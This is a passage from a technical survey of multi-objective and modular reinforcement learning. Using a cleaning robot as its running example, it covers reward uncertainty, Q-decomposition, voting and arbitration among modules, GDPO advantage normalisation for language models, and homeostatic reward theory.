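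This reasoning assumes that one of the signals is exactly right, but both proxies can be wrong. In the earlier loading-bay example, cleaning only the corridors scored (1, 2) on dust and battery charge, while staying in the loading bay scored (2, 3). The loading-bay policy dominates, so an algorithm that looked for the Pareto front would discard the corridor policy, even though it was better on the true objective.

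*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training agents when the right reward is uncertain. The method assigns a probability to each possible reward function, lets the agent make several attempts, and scores the attempts by the best one under each reward function. With two attempts, the cleaning robot should choose a floor at random each time. Whichever floor matters, there is a 75% chance that at least one attempt is on it, so the expected score is 7.5, compared with 5 for repeating one floor and 4 for cleaning both floors in each attempt. Scoring by the best attempt makes sense for a language model that can offer several answers for a person to choose from, but not for a robot that gets one chance to clean before the client arrives.

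GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method on a language model that solved maths problems and received rewards from eight judges. In different versions of the test, six, three or one of the judges had the correct answer, and the model had no information about which ones. The method worked better with wrong judges than both standard training and cautious methods that used the lowest reward or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. This is evidence that treating signals as uncertain guesses can help when many of them are wrong. But each problem was a single-step task, and the experiment did not test adaptation to a changing environment.

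### What the weights mean and how to judge success

When the signals are objectives, their weights express preferences. If a company gives the upper floor a weight of 0.7, no fact about the building could prove that weight wrong. Weights on proxies instead express how far the company trusts each one, so evidence can correct them. For example, if the booking system listed the client as upstairs but the client turns up downstairs, the company should give that system less weight.

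Weights can also be set to help the agent learn. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts them during training without assuming any human preferences. A signal gets more weight if learning from it would also help with the other signals, and if the agent still has a lot to learn from it. A high weight here doesn't mean that anyone values or trusts the signal more.

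Some ways of combining signals make sense only for proxies. One rule in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance between the rewards. If two signals on the same scale both estimate how clean the floors are, a large gap between them is a sign that at least one is inaccurate. But if one signal measures cleanliness and the other measures the electricity bill, both can be accurate and still differ widely, and penalizing the gap would give a robot with clean floors and a high bill a reason to make the floors dirtier.

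*Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (Shelton, 2000) is an early statement of the problem. Shelton imagined a home entertainment system that chooses television programs for whoever is in the room, and each resident uses a dial to reward it. A resident who gives rewards twice as large shouldn't get twice the control, and the total reward doesn't show who is pleased. Shelton's solution gives each source of reward an equal vote on the agent's behavior. The algorithm looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which no source could get a better result for itself by changing only its own vote.

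In one of Shelton's tests, the agent could go round either of two loops, and each of the two reward sources rewarded a different loop. An agent trained on the sum of the rewards would have no reason to leave its first loop. Shelton's agent picked a loop at random each time it reached the junction. If one source disappeared, the agent switched to the policy the other source rewarded, without any more learning.

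Equal votes are a fair way to treat residents with different tastes, but a broken dust sensor should not be given equal weight. If the two sources were equally trusted proxies for one aim, staying in one loop would do as well on average as alternating. Recording the source of each reward is useful either way, because the company can then drop a sensor that fails.

The designer may also need a different output from training. As Ding and colleagues explain, one policy is enough if the user knows the utility function in advance. A traveller with a fixed budget, for example, needs only one route. If the user doesn't know it yet, or might change their mind, the algorithm should return a set of policies to choose from. With several proxies for one aim, the company ultimately wants one policy that does well on the true objective, although it may keep several policies until it learns which proxy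 to trust. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) suggests using multi-policy learning in this way when a single objective is uncertain.

Measures of success don't transfer so easily. Multi-objective researchers often use the hypervolume, which is the size of the region that a set of returns dominates, measured from a reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the set containing (10, 0) and (0, 10) has a hypervolume of 0, and adding (4, 4) raises it to 16. But the extra policy doesn't benefit the company if only one floor matters and the company isn't averse to risk.

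Hypervolume can mislead even when the signals are real objectives. In a multiplayer battle game, de las Heras Molins and colleagues found that an ordinary PPO agent, which ignored the user's preferences, scored 1.33 on hypervolume, while an agent that took them into account scored 0.37.

### Correlated objectives

Some signals differ but have nearly the same best policies. Brys, Nowé and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence*, call these correlated objectives. Let ε be the largest difference in return that the designer doesn't care about, which can vary from one objective to another. Let S* be the set of policies that are within ε of the best on at least one objective. The objectives are correlated if, on every objective,

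(highest return in S*) − (lowest return in S*) ≤ ε

Suppose ε is 0.5 for both signals and there are four policies, with returns of (10, 9.6), (9.7, 10), (7, 2) and (2, 7). Only the first two belong to S*. They differ by 0.3 on one signal and 0.4 on the other, so the signals are correlated. The designer would be happy with either policy and mainly cares how quickly the agent finds one. In the two-floor example, S* contains (10, 0) and (0, 10), which differ by 10 on each signal, so those signals aren't correlated.

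The definition doesn't cover the worse policies, so two proxies can be both inconsistent and correlated. In this example, the proxies rank (7, 2) and (2, 7) in opposite orders, which doesn't matter while better policies are available. If the builders then make the first two policies impossible, S* consists of (7, 2) and (2, 7). These differ by 5 on each signal, so the proxies are no longer correlated. Correlated signals can also agree on a policy that is bad for the true objective.

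Brys and colleagues tested two correlated objectives, average delay and throughput (the number of cars getting through), in a traffic light simulation. Agents that learned from delay alone ended with an average delay of 38.9 seconds and a throughput of 1.72. Agents that learned from throughput alone did worse on both measures, with a delay of 55.3 seconds and a throughput of 1.46. Nearly the same policies do well on both signals, but delay was much easier to learn from.

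A weighted sum of the two signals, with tuned weights, reached a delay of 38.8 seconds, about the same as training on delay alone, and learned slightly faster. The paper's own method, which switches between signals according to how confident the agent is in each, reached 38.6 seconds. Using both signals mainly avoided the risk of picking the wrong one, which could help a designer who doesn't know which is easier to learn from. The experiment measured learning speed and final performance, but not recovery after a change.

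### When preferences change

Multi-objective methods do address one kind of change, a change in what the user wants. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) worked on changing preferences, and Abels and colleagues (2019) applied deep reinforcement learning to the problem. According to Li (2024), in *Multi-expert Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 method learns action values that depend on both the state and the user's preferences, and focuses on adapting while the agent is in use. Li treats a shift in preferences as a form of non-stationarity, because new preference weights amount to a new reward function.

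A common approach now is to train a single policy that takes the weights as an extra input. De las Heras Molins and colleagues describe a version based on PPO. Training typically uses new random weights in each episode, and the network estimates a separate return for each objective. The algorithm applies the weights to these estimates when it updates the policy. After training, the user can change the agent's behavior by entering new weights, without retraining it.

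Separate estimates also let an agent re-evaluate its old policies when the weights change, without taking any more steps in the environment. A policy with returns of (6, 2) is worth 4 with weights of 0.5 each and 2.4 with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Successor features, a method for transferring what an agent has learned to tasks with new rewards, rely on the same calculation. Mertens and colleagues note that successor features are equivalent to multi-objective reinforcement learning with a weighted sum.

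The approach can work in the middle of a task. In a game of Tetris, de las Heras Molins and colleagues started with equal weights on dropping pieces quickly and making combinations, then halfway through put all the weight on rotating pieces. After a short delay, the agent rotated pieces much more often. This was a single illustrative game. They also measured how consistently each objective's return rose with its weight, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Tetris, the three results were between 0.70 and 0.87. In a version of Snake, one result was −0.66, so giving that objective more weight tended to lower its return. They suggest that the design of the reward may be the cause.

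Recent work applies the idea to robots. *PCHC* (2026) trains a single humanoid robot policy that can adjust to different preferences. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first trains a policy that accepts any weights and freezes it, then trains a second network to set the weights according to the robot's current state. That network changes the weights less often than the robot acts, and training penalises abrupt changes, so the robot doesn't switch erratically between priorities.

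These methods help when the importance of the signals changes, but the signals still have to be right. If the builders move a wall, the agent's estimates may be out of date for every set of weights. If the dust sensor starts reading too high on carpet, the company can set that signal's weight to 0, but only if it knows the sensor is at fault and has another reliable signal.

If both signals are wrong in the same way, no weights will help. With weights w₁ on dust and w₂ on battery charge, the loading-bay policy beats the corridor policy by

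w₁(2 − 1) + w₂(3 − 2) = w₁ + w₂ = 1

The robot will choose the loading bay whatever the weights are, so the company would need to add a new signal or correct an existing one.

### Is a single reward enough?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward, defined as a single number. They pointed out that this number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and a preference for or against risk. They also argued that solving the general problem of maximising reward would solve special cases such as multi-objective learning, whereas a solution to a special case usually doesn't generalise.

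Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. They accepted that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation, but argued that it can't represent every kind of utility. Weighted sums miss the concave parts of the Pareto front. A single number also can't represent a strict order of priority, such as one in which any gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. An agent that learns about each signal separately can also adapt almost at once when its goals change, unlike one that has only seen the total.

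Vamplew and colleagues' other main argument is about safety. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that develops general intelligence because it gets a reward for each round pebble it collects. Vamplew and colleagues compared this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They argued that separate objectives let people see which trade-off the agent made and adjust it. They also pointed to animals, which have separate needs such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. A defender of the single reward could answer that evolution had only one criterion, reproduction, and still produced animals with many internal signals. Vamplew and colleagues agreed that an artificial agent might develop such signals itself, but thought it more practical to build them in.

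Who is right about the two floors depends partly on how the tenants judge the cleaning. If they judge each day separately, a single reward is enough, because the robot can record the day's cleaning in its state and the company can reward it at the end of the day with the smaller of the two totals. If they judge by the long-run average, the best option is the coin toss, with a utility of 5. But the coin toss's expected reward is the average of the expected rewards of the two policies it chooses between, so no single reward for a day's cleaning can make it better than both. The company would have to make each day's reward depend on what the robot did on earlier days.

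Silver and colleagues' position is stronger when the signals are proxies for one aim. Because there is only one true objective, a designer who isn't averse to risk can in principle train the agent on a single number, the expected true reward given the evidence so far. But that number has to change as the designer learns which proxies to trust. With equal weights, signals of (5, 5) and (10, 0) both give a reward of 5, and an agent that has learned only from the combined reward can't tell how much of it came from a proxy that later turns out to be wrong. So Vamplew and colleagues' case for keeping the signals separate still holds for proxies. Their safety argument is weaker here, because an extra proxy helps only if it captures something the others miss.

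## Ways to combine reward signals in one agent

An agent with several reward signals takes only one action at a time, so it has to combine the signals at some stage in choosing that action. In the table below, rᵢ is one of the signals, wᵢ is its weight, and Qᵢ denotes the action values the agent has learned from that signal alone.

| Where the signals meet | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| In the reward | Learn one Q from w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, then take the action with the highest Q(s, a) |
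| In the values | Learn each Qᵢ separately, then take the action with the highest w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … |
| In the action, by vote | Learn each Qᵢ, rank the actions by each one, then take the action with the most points |
| In the action, by strength | Learn each Qᵢ, then take the action with the highest single value under any signal |
| In time | Pick one signal i for an episode or phase, then take the action with the highest Qᵢ(s, a) until it ends |

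An agent that adds up the rewards is a single learner with one value function. The other rules for combining rewards need a modular agent, which has a separate value function, called a module, for each signal.

### Adding rewards or adding values

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposed splitting an agent into modules, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each module sends a Q-value for every possible action to a central arbitrator, which adds up the values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), which does this with a neural network that has one set of outputs for each part of the reward.

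For a fixed policy π, it makes no difference whether the agent adds the rewards or the values:

Q^π(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ(w₁r₁,ₜ + w₂r₂,ₜ)] = w₁E[Σₜ γᵗr₁,ₜ] + w₂E[Σₜ γᵗr₂,ₜ] = w₁Q₁^π(s, a) + w₂Q₂^π(s, a)

Suppose the cleaning robot's round brings dust rewards of 2 and then 1, and complaint rewards of −1 and then 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the dust rewards are worth 2.9 and the complaint rewards −1, for a total of 1.9. Adding the two rewards at each step first gives 1 and then 1, which is also worth 1.9.

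So splitting the reward does not change the objective. If a modular agent outperforms a single learner with the same signals and weights, it must be because the modular agent learns differently.

The result holds only if all the modules use the same discount factor and evaluate the same policy. Some modular models deliberately drop the first condition. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, modelled how 25 people walked through a virtual room, using separate modules for following a path, avoiding obstacles and collecting targets. Each module had its own discount factor, because people may look further ahead for one subtask than for another. The sum of the modules' values is then no longer the value of one summed reward with one discount factor.

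### When every module's values assume full control

Ordinary Q-learning breaks the second condition. It updates each module towards

rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where the maximum picks the next action that is best for signal i. Each module therefore values the future as if it were going to choose every later action itself. Russell and Zimdars called this the illusion of control, according to *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

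*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of the damage. A robot can go left, go right or wait. Going left gives module 1 a reward of 1, going right gives module 2 a reward of 1, and either move ends the episode. Waiting gives no reward and leaves the robot where it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Action | Q₁ | Q₂ | Sum | Correct value |
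| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Module 1 values waiting at 0.9 because the robot could go left on the next step, and module 2 values it at 0.9 because the robot could go right. Adding these values gives waiting a total of 1.8, higher than the total for either move, even though the robot can't go both ways. The same thing happens at every step, so the robot waits forever and gets a return of 0. A single learner trained on the summed reward would have the correct values and move at once.

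Waiting scores higher than moving left or right, by 1.8 to 1, so choosing at random between equally good actions wouldn't help. With rewards of r₁ and r₂ and a discount factor of γ, the robot gets stuck whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than both r₁ and r₂. This happens when γ is above 0.5 if the rewards are equal, and above 0.75 if one is three times the other.

The sum of the modules' best values is at least as high as the best total value of any single action, and the two are equal only if some action is best for every module. The error therefore appears where the modules have different best actions, which a designer has to expect when the proxies are inconsistent.

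Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, found the same failure in a grid world with gold worth 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ended the episode. An HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure, then pushed against a wall until time ran out. Its gold module gave a high value to every action that kept the episode going, because the agent could still fetch gold later. The delay only slightly lowered the treasure module's values.

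Lowering the discount factor γ can keep the agent from getting stuck, but it also makes the agent short-sighted. Laroche and colleagues prove that an agent can't get stuck if its moves are deterministic and can be undone, no reward is negative, and γ is at most 1/(number of actions − 1). For a robot that moves in four directions, the limit is 1/3, so a reward ten steps further away counts about 1/60,000 as much.

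The better remedy is to make every module evaluate what the whole agent does. An algorithm called Sarsa uses the update

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ]

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next, and is the same for every module. Suppose α is 1 and the robot keeps waiting. Each module's value for waiting falls from 0.9 to 0.81, so the sum falls from 1.8 to 1.62. After six updates it is about 0.96, which is less than the 1 for going left or right, and the robot moves. Russell and Zimdars report that modules trained with Sarsa reach the globally optimal policy, while modules trained with Q-learning don't.

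In on-policy learning, the modules learn about the policy the agent actually follows, so if the agent explores by taking random actions, the modules' values include the effects of those actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this problem by finding the action a⁺ with the highest sum of values in the next state, then updating every module towards the target rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a⁺). They prove that with tables of values, the agent learns the best policy and each module learns its correct share of the value. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes a neural-network method, RD², that uses the same target.

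With this fix, splitting the reward among modules does little by itself. If every module sees the full state and starts with values of zero, the modules' updates add up to exactly the Q-learning update for the summed reward. Given the same experience, the modular agent would rank every action the same way as a single learner trained on the summed reward.

### Why split at all?

A modular agent can learn faster if each module needs only part of the state. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) describe a 5 × 5 grid with a rabbit, some food and a wolf. A single learner has to distinguish 25³ = 15,625 states. A food-finding module can ignore the wolf and a wolf-avoiding module can ignore the food, so each has only 625 states. Zhang and colleagues point out that the amount of computation adds up across modules but multiplies in a single learner.

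The saving is likely to be smaller when the signals are all proxies for one aim. A wolf's position is unrelated to the position of food, but dust and complaints both depend on which rooms the robot has cleaned and when, so a module for either signal might need nearly the whole state.

Separate values can also be easier for a neural network to learn. Van Seijen and colleagues tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with fruit in five of ten possible places. HRA and DQN used the same network and differed only in that HRA learned from a separate reward for each of the ten places, while DQN learned from the total. HRA did clearly better. A random policy collected the training data for both agents, so better exploration can't explain the result.

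In another test, each set of HRA's outputs received only the agent's position and the state of that set's fruit. This improved HRA further, but DQN performed worse with the same network.

A smaller experiment by Laroche and colleagues suggests why. They computed the correct values for a fruit-collecting task and trained networks to reproduce them from 1,000 examples, so the networks didn't have to find a policy. When the values are exact, the single-reward target leads to a much better policy than the sum of the modules' own optimal values. But the networks learned the sum so much more easily that they performed better with it, and they learned even faster when it was split into one value per fruit. An agent can therefore do better with a less accurate target if it can learn that target well.

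Laroche and colleagues also compared update rules in a maze game with 75 possible fruit positions, two ghosts and about 10²⁸ states. When each module assumed it had full control of the agent, the agent collected fruit almost perfectly with a discount factor of γ = 0.4, but with γ = 0.9 it walked to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close.

Modules that learned about the agent's joint policy did almost as well with γ = 0.9 as the short-sighted agent did with γ = 0.4, and they did better when the experimenters added noise to the rewards. The noise masked the heavily discounted rewards from distant fruit, so the short-sighted agent could no longer detect it. That agent did worse than the joint-policy agent even when the latter's rewards had 100 times the noise variance. Theory doesn't guarantee that joint-policy modules will converge if each observes only part of the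 state, though they did in all these experiments.

A third option, which van Seijen and colleagues found best for HRA in the fruit task, is for each module to learn the value of acting at random from the next step on. Since that policy is fixed, the values add up correctly and the agent can't get stuck as in the waiting example. But an agent that picks actions by these values is too cautious near danger, because a random walk beside a ghost often runs into it. In the maze game, the agent seldom collected all the fruit.

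In both tasks, the fruit was in new places each episode, but the agents could see it, and the rules and rewards stayed the same. The experiments are evidence that splitting a reward can speed up learning, but none of them changed the environment after training.

### Votes, strength and an arbitrator

Rules that combine signals in the action don't need to add up values at all. Suppose the cleaning robot is at a junction and its three modules have these values:

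| | Lobby | Corridor | Stairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dust | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Area | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Absence of complaints | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Sum of values | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Points (2 for a first choice, 1 for a second) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Highest single value | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The robot goes to the corridor if it adds the values, to the lobby if the modules vote, and to the stairs if the strongest module chooses. Strength can also be measured by how much value a module would lose if another module chose, which gives the same result here. Voting doesn't account for the corridor being nearly as good as the lobby for dust and area and much better for complaints. The strongest-module rule uses only one of the three signals.

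If the company again records dust in units a tenth of the size, the dust values become 50, 40 and 0, and the lobby has the highest sum (54) and the highest single value (50). Only the vote gives the same result as before. Differences in scale can be large in practice. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where the rewards differ in size by three orders of magnitude.

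No rule has all the properties a designer might want. Simpkins and Isbell describe a 2006 result by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, who applied Arrow's theorem about elections to modules. If there are at least three actions, no rule can do all of the following: work for every set of modules, follow a unanimous preference, compare two actions without regard to a third, ignore changes in a module's scale, and stop any one module from always getting its way. Adding the values makes the choice depend on each module's scale. Under a points vote, the choice between the lobby and the corridor can depend on how the modules rank a third action, the stairs.

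Simpkins and Isbell's own method, Arbi-Q, drops the last condition by adding a dictator, an arbitrator that learns which module to follow in each state. At each step the arbitrator picks a module, and the agent takes the action with the highest value under that module's estimates, apart from some random exploration. The arbitrator then updates its estimates from its own reward, and each module updates from its own signal.

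In a test on the rabbit and wolf task, multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten lowered the score of an agent that added up the values of Sarsa modules. Arbi-Q's score did not change, and was about the same as the other agent's score when the modules' reward scales matched.

The comparison favors Arbi-Q in one respect, because its arbitrator learned from the same score the experimenters used to judge the agents, while the agent that added values never received it. A company with such a score for its robot would have little need for proxies. If the company has no such score, the arbitrator's reward is another proxy, and an error in it affects every choice between modules.

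In *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues trained separate modules with different shaping rewards and combined the modules by a rank-based vote. They used a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill and loses 1 point per step. The shaping rewards encouraged the car to move right, gain height or gain speed.

Without the speed module, the vote averaged −211 points per episode over 1,000 runs, compared with −283 for the best single shaping reward and −336 for no shaping. With the speed module, the vote averaged −169, slightly worse than the −159 for speed alone. So voting protected against relying on a poor signal, but didn't improve on the best one, speed.

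The car acted at random throughout training, so the gain came from faster learning, not better exploration. The setup also favors voting, because potential-based shaping signals all share the same best policy and differ only in how quickly the agent can learn from them.

### Following the most reliable signal

Adaptive objective selection, which Brys and colleagues tested on traffic lights, chooses each action using a single reward signal. The agent learns action values for every signal in parallel. In each state, it measures how clearly each signal's estimates separate the actions and uses the signal with the clearest separation.

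The tested version needs no extra memory. The agent lays several overlapping grids over the set of states and stores a number on each tile for each action and signal. An action's value under a signal is the sum of its numbers on the tiles that cover the current state. To compare two actions, the agent applies a statistical test to the tile-by-tile differences under each signal, then follows the signal whose differences are least likely to be due to chance. Suppose the differences on four tiles are 2, −1, 1.5 and −0.5 under one signal, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 under another. The first signal has the larger total, 2 against 0.5, but chance could easily produce it. The agent follows the second signal because its differences, though small, are consistent. Multiplying a signal by ten doesn't change the result of the test.

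In the traffic simulation, each of four crossings had its own agent, and Brys and colleagues averaged the results over 100 runs:

| Training signal | Final delay (seconds) | Cumulative delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay alone | 38.91 ± 0.53 | 21,747 ± 147 |
| Throughput alone | 55.32 ± 10.08 | 32,617 ± 6,483 |
| Weighted sum, tuned weights | 38.84 ± 0.69 | 21,154 ± 146 |
| Adaptive objective selection | 38.56 ± 0.64 | 20,927 ± 201 |

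Cumulative delay is lower when the agents learn faster. Brys and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the other three, but some of the differences are small, and the paper doesn't define the margins after the ± signs. In a t-test on the published figures, the method differs significantly from using throughput alone, whether the margins are standard deviations or 95% confidence intervals. Its cumulative delay is also significantly lower than that of using delay alone in either case.

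The method's final leads of 0.28 seconds over the weighted sum and 0.35 seconds over delay alone are significant if the margins are standard deviations, but not if they are confidence intervals. The 0.07-second difference between delay alone and the weighted sum isn't significant in either case. Even if the method's lead over the weighted sum is real, it is less than 1%, and it was measured in an environment that did not change.

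The method's main advantage may be that it needs no tuning. The weighted sum needed weights of 0.04 on delay and 0.96 on throughput. The method had no weights, and after learning it followed throughput more than 70% of the time, although agents trained on throughput alone had done worst. Fixed weights also can't adjust to the situation. Throughput was most useful when the longer queue had the green light, and delay was relatively more useful when the queues were balanced or the longer one faced a red light.

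A second experiment tested the effect of scale more directly. Two predators had to catch a fleeing prey on a grid, with help from three shaping rewards. When these rewards had similar sizes, the predators eventually needed 88 steps with the method, 90 with the best shaping reward alone and 94 with a weighted sum. With the original, much larger sizes, they still needed 88 steps with the method, but 103 with a sum whose weights had been adjusted. They needed 452 steps with only the reward for staying close to the prey, which had been the best shaping reward when the sizes were similar.

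There is a catch for anyone who wants to apply this to proxies. The test measures how sure the agent is about the value of a signal, not whether the signal is right about the true objective. A dust sensor that always reads too high on carpet would produce very consistent estimates, and the robot would follow it with confidence. (Rules that guard against wrong proxies, such as trusting the most pessimistic one, have a different purpose.)

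### Taking turns

An agent can also switch between signals over time. In Scheduled Auxiliary Control, a 2018 method for training robots, a scheduler picks one of several signals for part of an episode, and the robot follows the policy for that signal until the scheduler picks again. Each policy learns from the data collected under all of them. Most of the signals, such as a reward for moving an object, are there only to help the robot learn a good policy for the main task.

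Turn-taking avoids the waiting problem because the robot goes left when module 1 has control and right when module 2 does. The signals' scales don't matter either, unless the scheduler compares one signal with another.

Turn-taking makes the robot ignore all but one signal during each phase. When the battery signal has control, the cleaning robot stops cleaning. Turn-taking also can't find compromises. With two floors, the robot alternates between cleaning the upper and the lower one, and never finds the policy that does some of each every day. A designer can limit both problems by using turns only in training and a different rule afterwards, since a modular agent has all the separate values that rule needs.

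### Scale in the training of language models

Developers of language models often combine several rewards, for example for correct answers, short answers and the right format. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Each answer gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

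A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

With several rewards, developers usually add them up and then apply this formula. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this loses information. Suppose two answers are scored on two rewards, each of which is either 0 or 1. If the answers' total rewards are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better answer now meets both criteria instead of one.

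Differences in scale between rewards are also a problem. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that a reward that varies a lot can dominate the sum, even if the designer gives the other rewards substantial weights.

Liu and colleagues' method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds up the advantages:

A_sum = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

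A final step rescales the totals over the whole training batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before this step, an answer that beats the other on one reward gets 0.71, and an answer that beats it on both gets 1.41.

Separate normalisation doesn't help when two rewards are exactly opposed. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the first reward is 1, 1 and 0 and the second is 0, 0 and 1. GRPO gives all three answers an advantage of 0, because their totals are equal. The paper claims that GDPO's advantages would not be zero, which is true for each reward separately, but one set is the negative of the other, so with equal weights they also add up to 0. Under either method, the model can learn from such rewards only if the designer gives one more weight than the other.

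The formula also magnifies small differences. Two answers with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 get the same advantages as two answers with rewards of 0 and 1, so a noisy reward with little real variation can have as much influence as an informative one.

GDPO did somewhat better than GRPO in a test by Liu and colleagues. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, to call software tools, with rewards for correctness and format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of outputs in the right format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they tried a simpler fix, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, no output had the right format.

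The results for mathematics were mixed. The rewards were for correct answers and for keeping within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the results were:

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% correct, 91.5% too long | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
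| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both accuracy and answer length, but training shortened all three models' answers at the expense of accuracy. The paper states that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO, which holds for length but not for accuracy. Across five sets of problems and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the 15 comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one.

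Other developers have since adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that improves prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses a version with weighted advantages to train a search agent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to include GDPO, also lists BNPO as a method for handling several rewards.

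Even when rewards have equal scales, an agent may favor the ones that are easier to earn. In the mathematics experiment, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B learned to keep its answers short within about 100 training steps under both methods, and its accuracy fell at first. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7B model, the share of overlong answers on AIME barely changed. It rose clearly only at 0.25.

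What worked better was a condition in the reward itself. The model got the reward for a short answer only if the answer was also correct:

r_length = 1 if the answer is short enough and correct, and 0 otherwise

With this rule and GDPO, the 7B model solved 57.7% of the AIME problems, more than before training, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. With GRPO instead, it solved 53.3%, and 29.2% were too long. The company could give its cleaning robot a similar rule, under which the robot gets no reward for saving electricity until the floors are clean. But the rule works for mathematics because the developers can check the answers. If the company can judge the floors only by the dust reading, an error in that reading would affect when the robot gets both rewards.

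## The experiment with one learner for each need

Most experiments on modular agents keep the environment the same throughout. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) changed the environment halfway through training and compared a modular agent with a single learner before and after the change. Their agent had four needs, like an animal's needs for food and water. This is close to the cleaning robot's situation, with the large difference that each need was a real objective, not a proxy.

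### Needs, drives and rewards

Homeostasis is the regulation of an internal quantity, such as body temperature, around a target level called the set-point. Keramati and Gutkin based a theory of reward on it in 2011. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews that theory. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what counts as a reward, whereas in this theory the reward for food or water depends on how much the body needs it.

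The agent has internal levels h₁, h₂ and so on, with set-points h₁*, h₂* and so on. The drive D measures how far the levels are from their set-points, and the reward for an action is the resulting fall in the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose food is the only need, the set-point is 5 and the drive is the square of the deviation. A meal that raises the level from 1 to 2 cuts the deviation from 4 to 3 and gives a reward of 16 − 9 = 7. The same meal gives a reward of only 1 if the level was 4, and −1 if the level was 5, because it then overshoots the set-point.

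An agent that maximises these rewards also keeps its future drives as low as possible, provided that it discounts. Writing Dₜ for the drive at step t, we can rearrange the return as

Σₜ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the highest return by minimising the discounted sum of later drives. Without discounting, the return over a run would be the starting drive minus the final one, and the agent would have no reason to eat early. Yoshida and colleagues note that the formula is very close to potential-based shaping. If the reward were Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁, every term except D₀ would cancel and every policy would get the same return.

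The agent observes its own levels, so its reward is a fixed function of what it observes, like the robot's reward for docking at different battery charges. The environment therefore doesn't count as changing just because the agent gets hungry, eats and gets hungry again.

### The grid and the two agents

Dulberg and colleagues built a grid world with four resources. Each resource is most abundant at a different corner of a square ten cells wide and falls off around that corner in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one cell. The agent starts in the middle and can move in four directions. It receives its four internal levels and the amounts of all four resources in the 3 × 3 block of cells around it.

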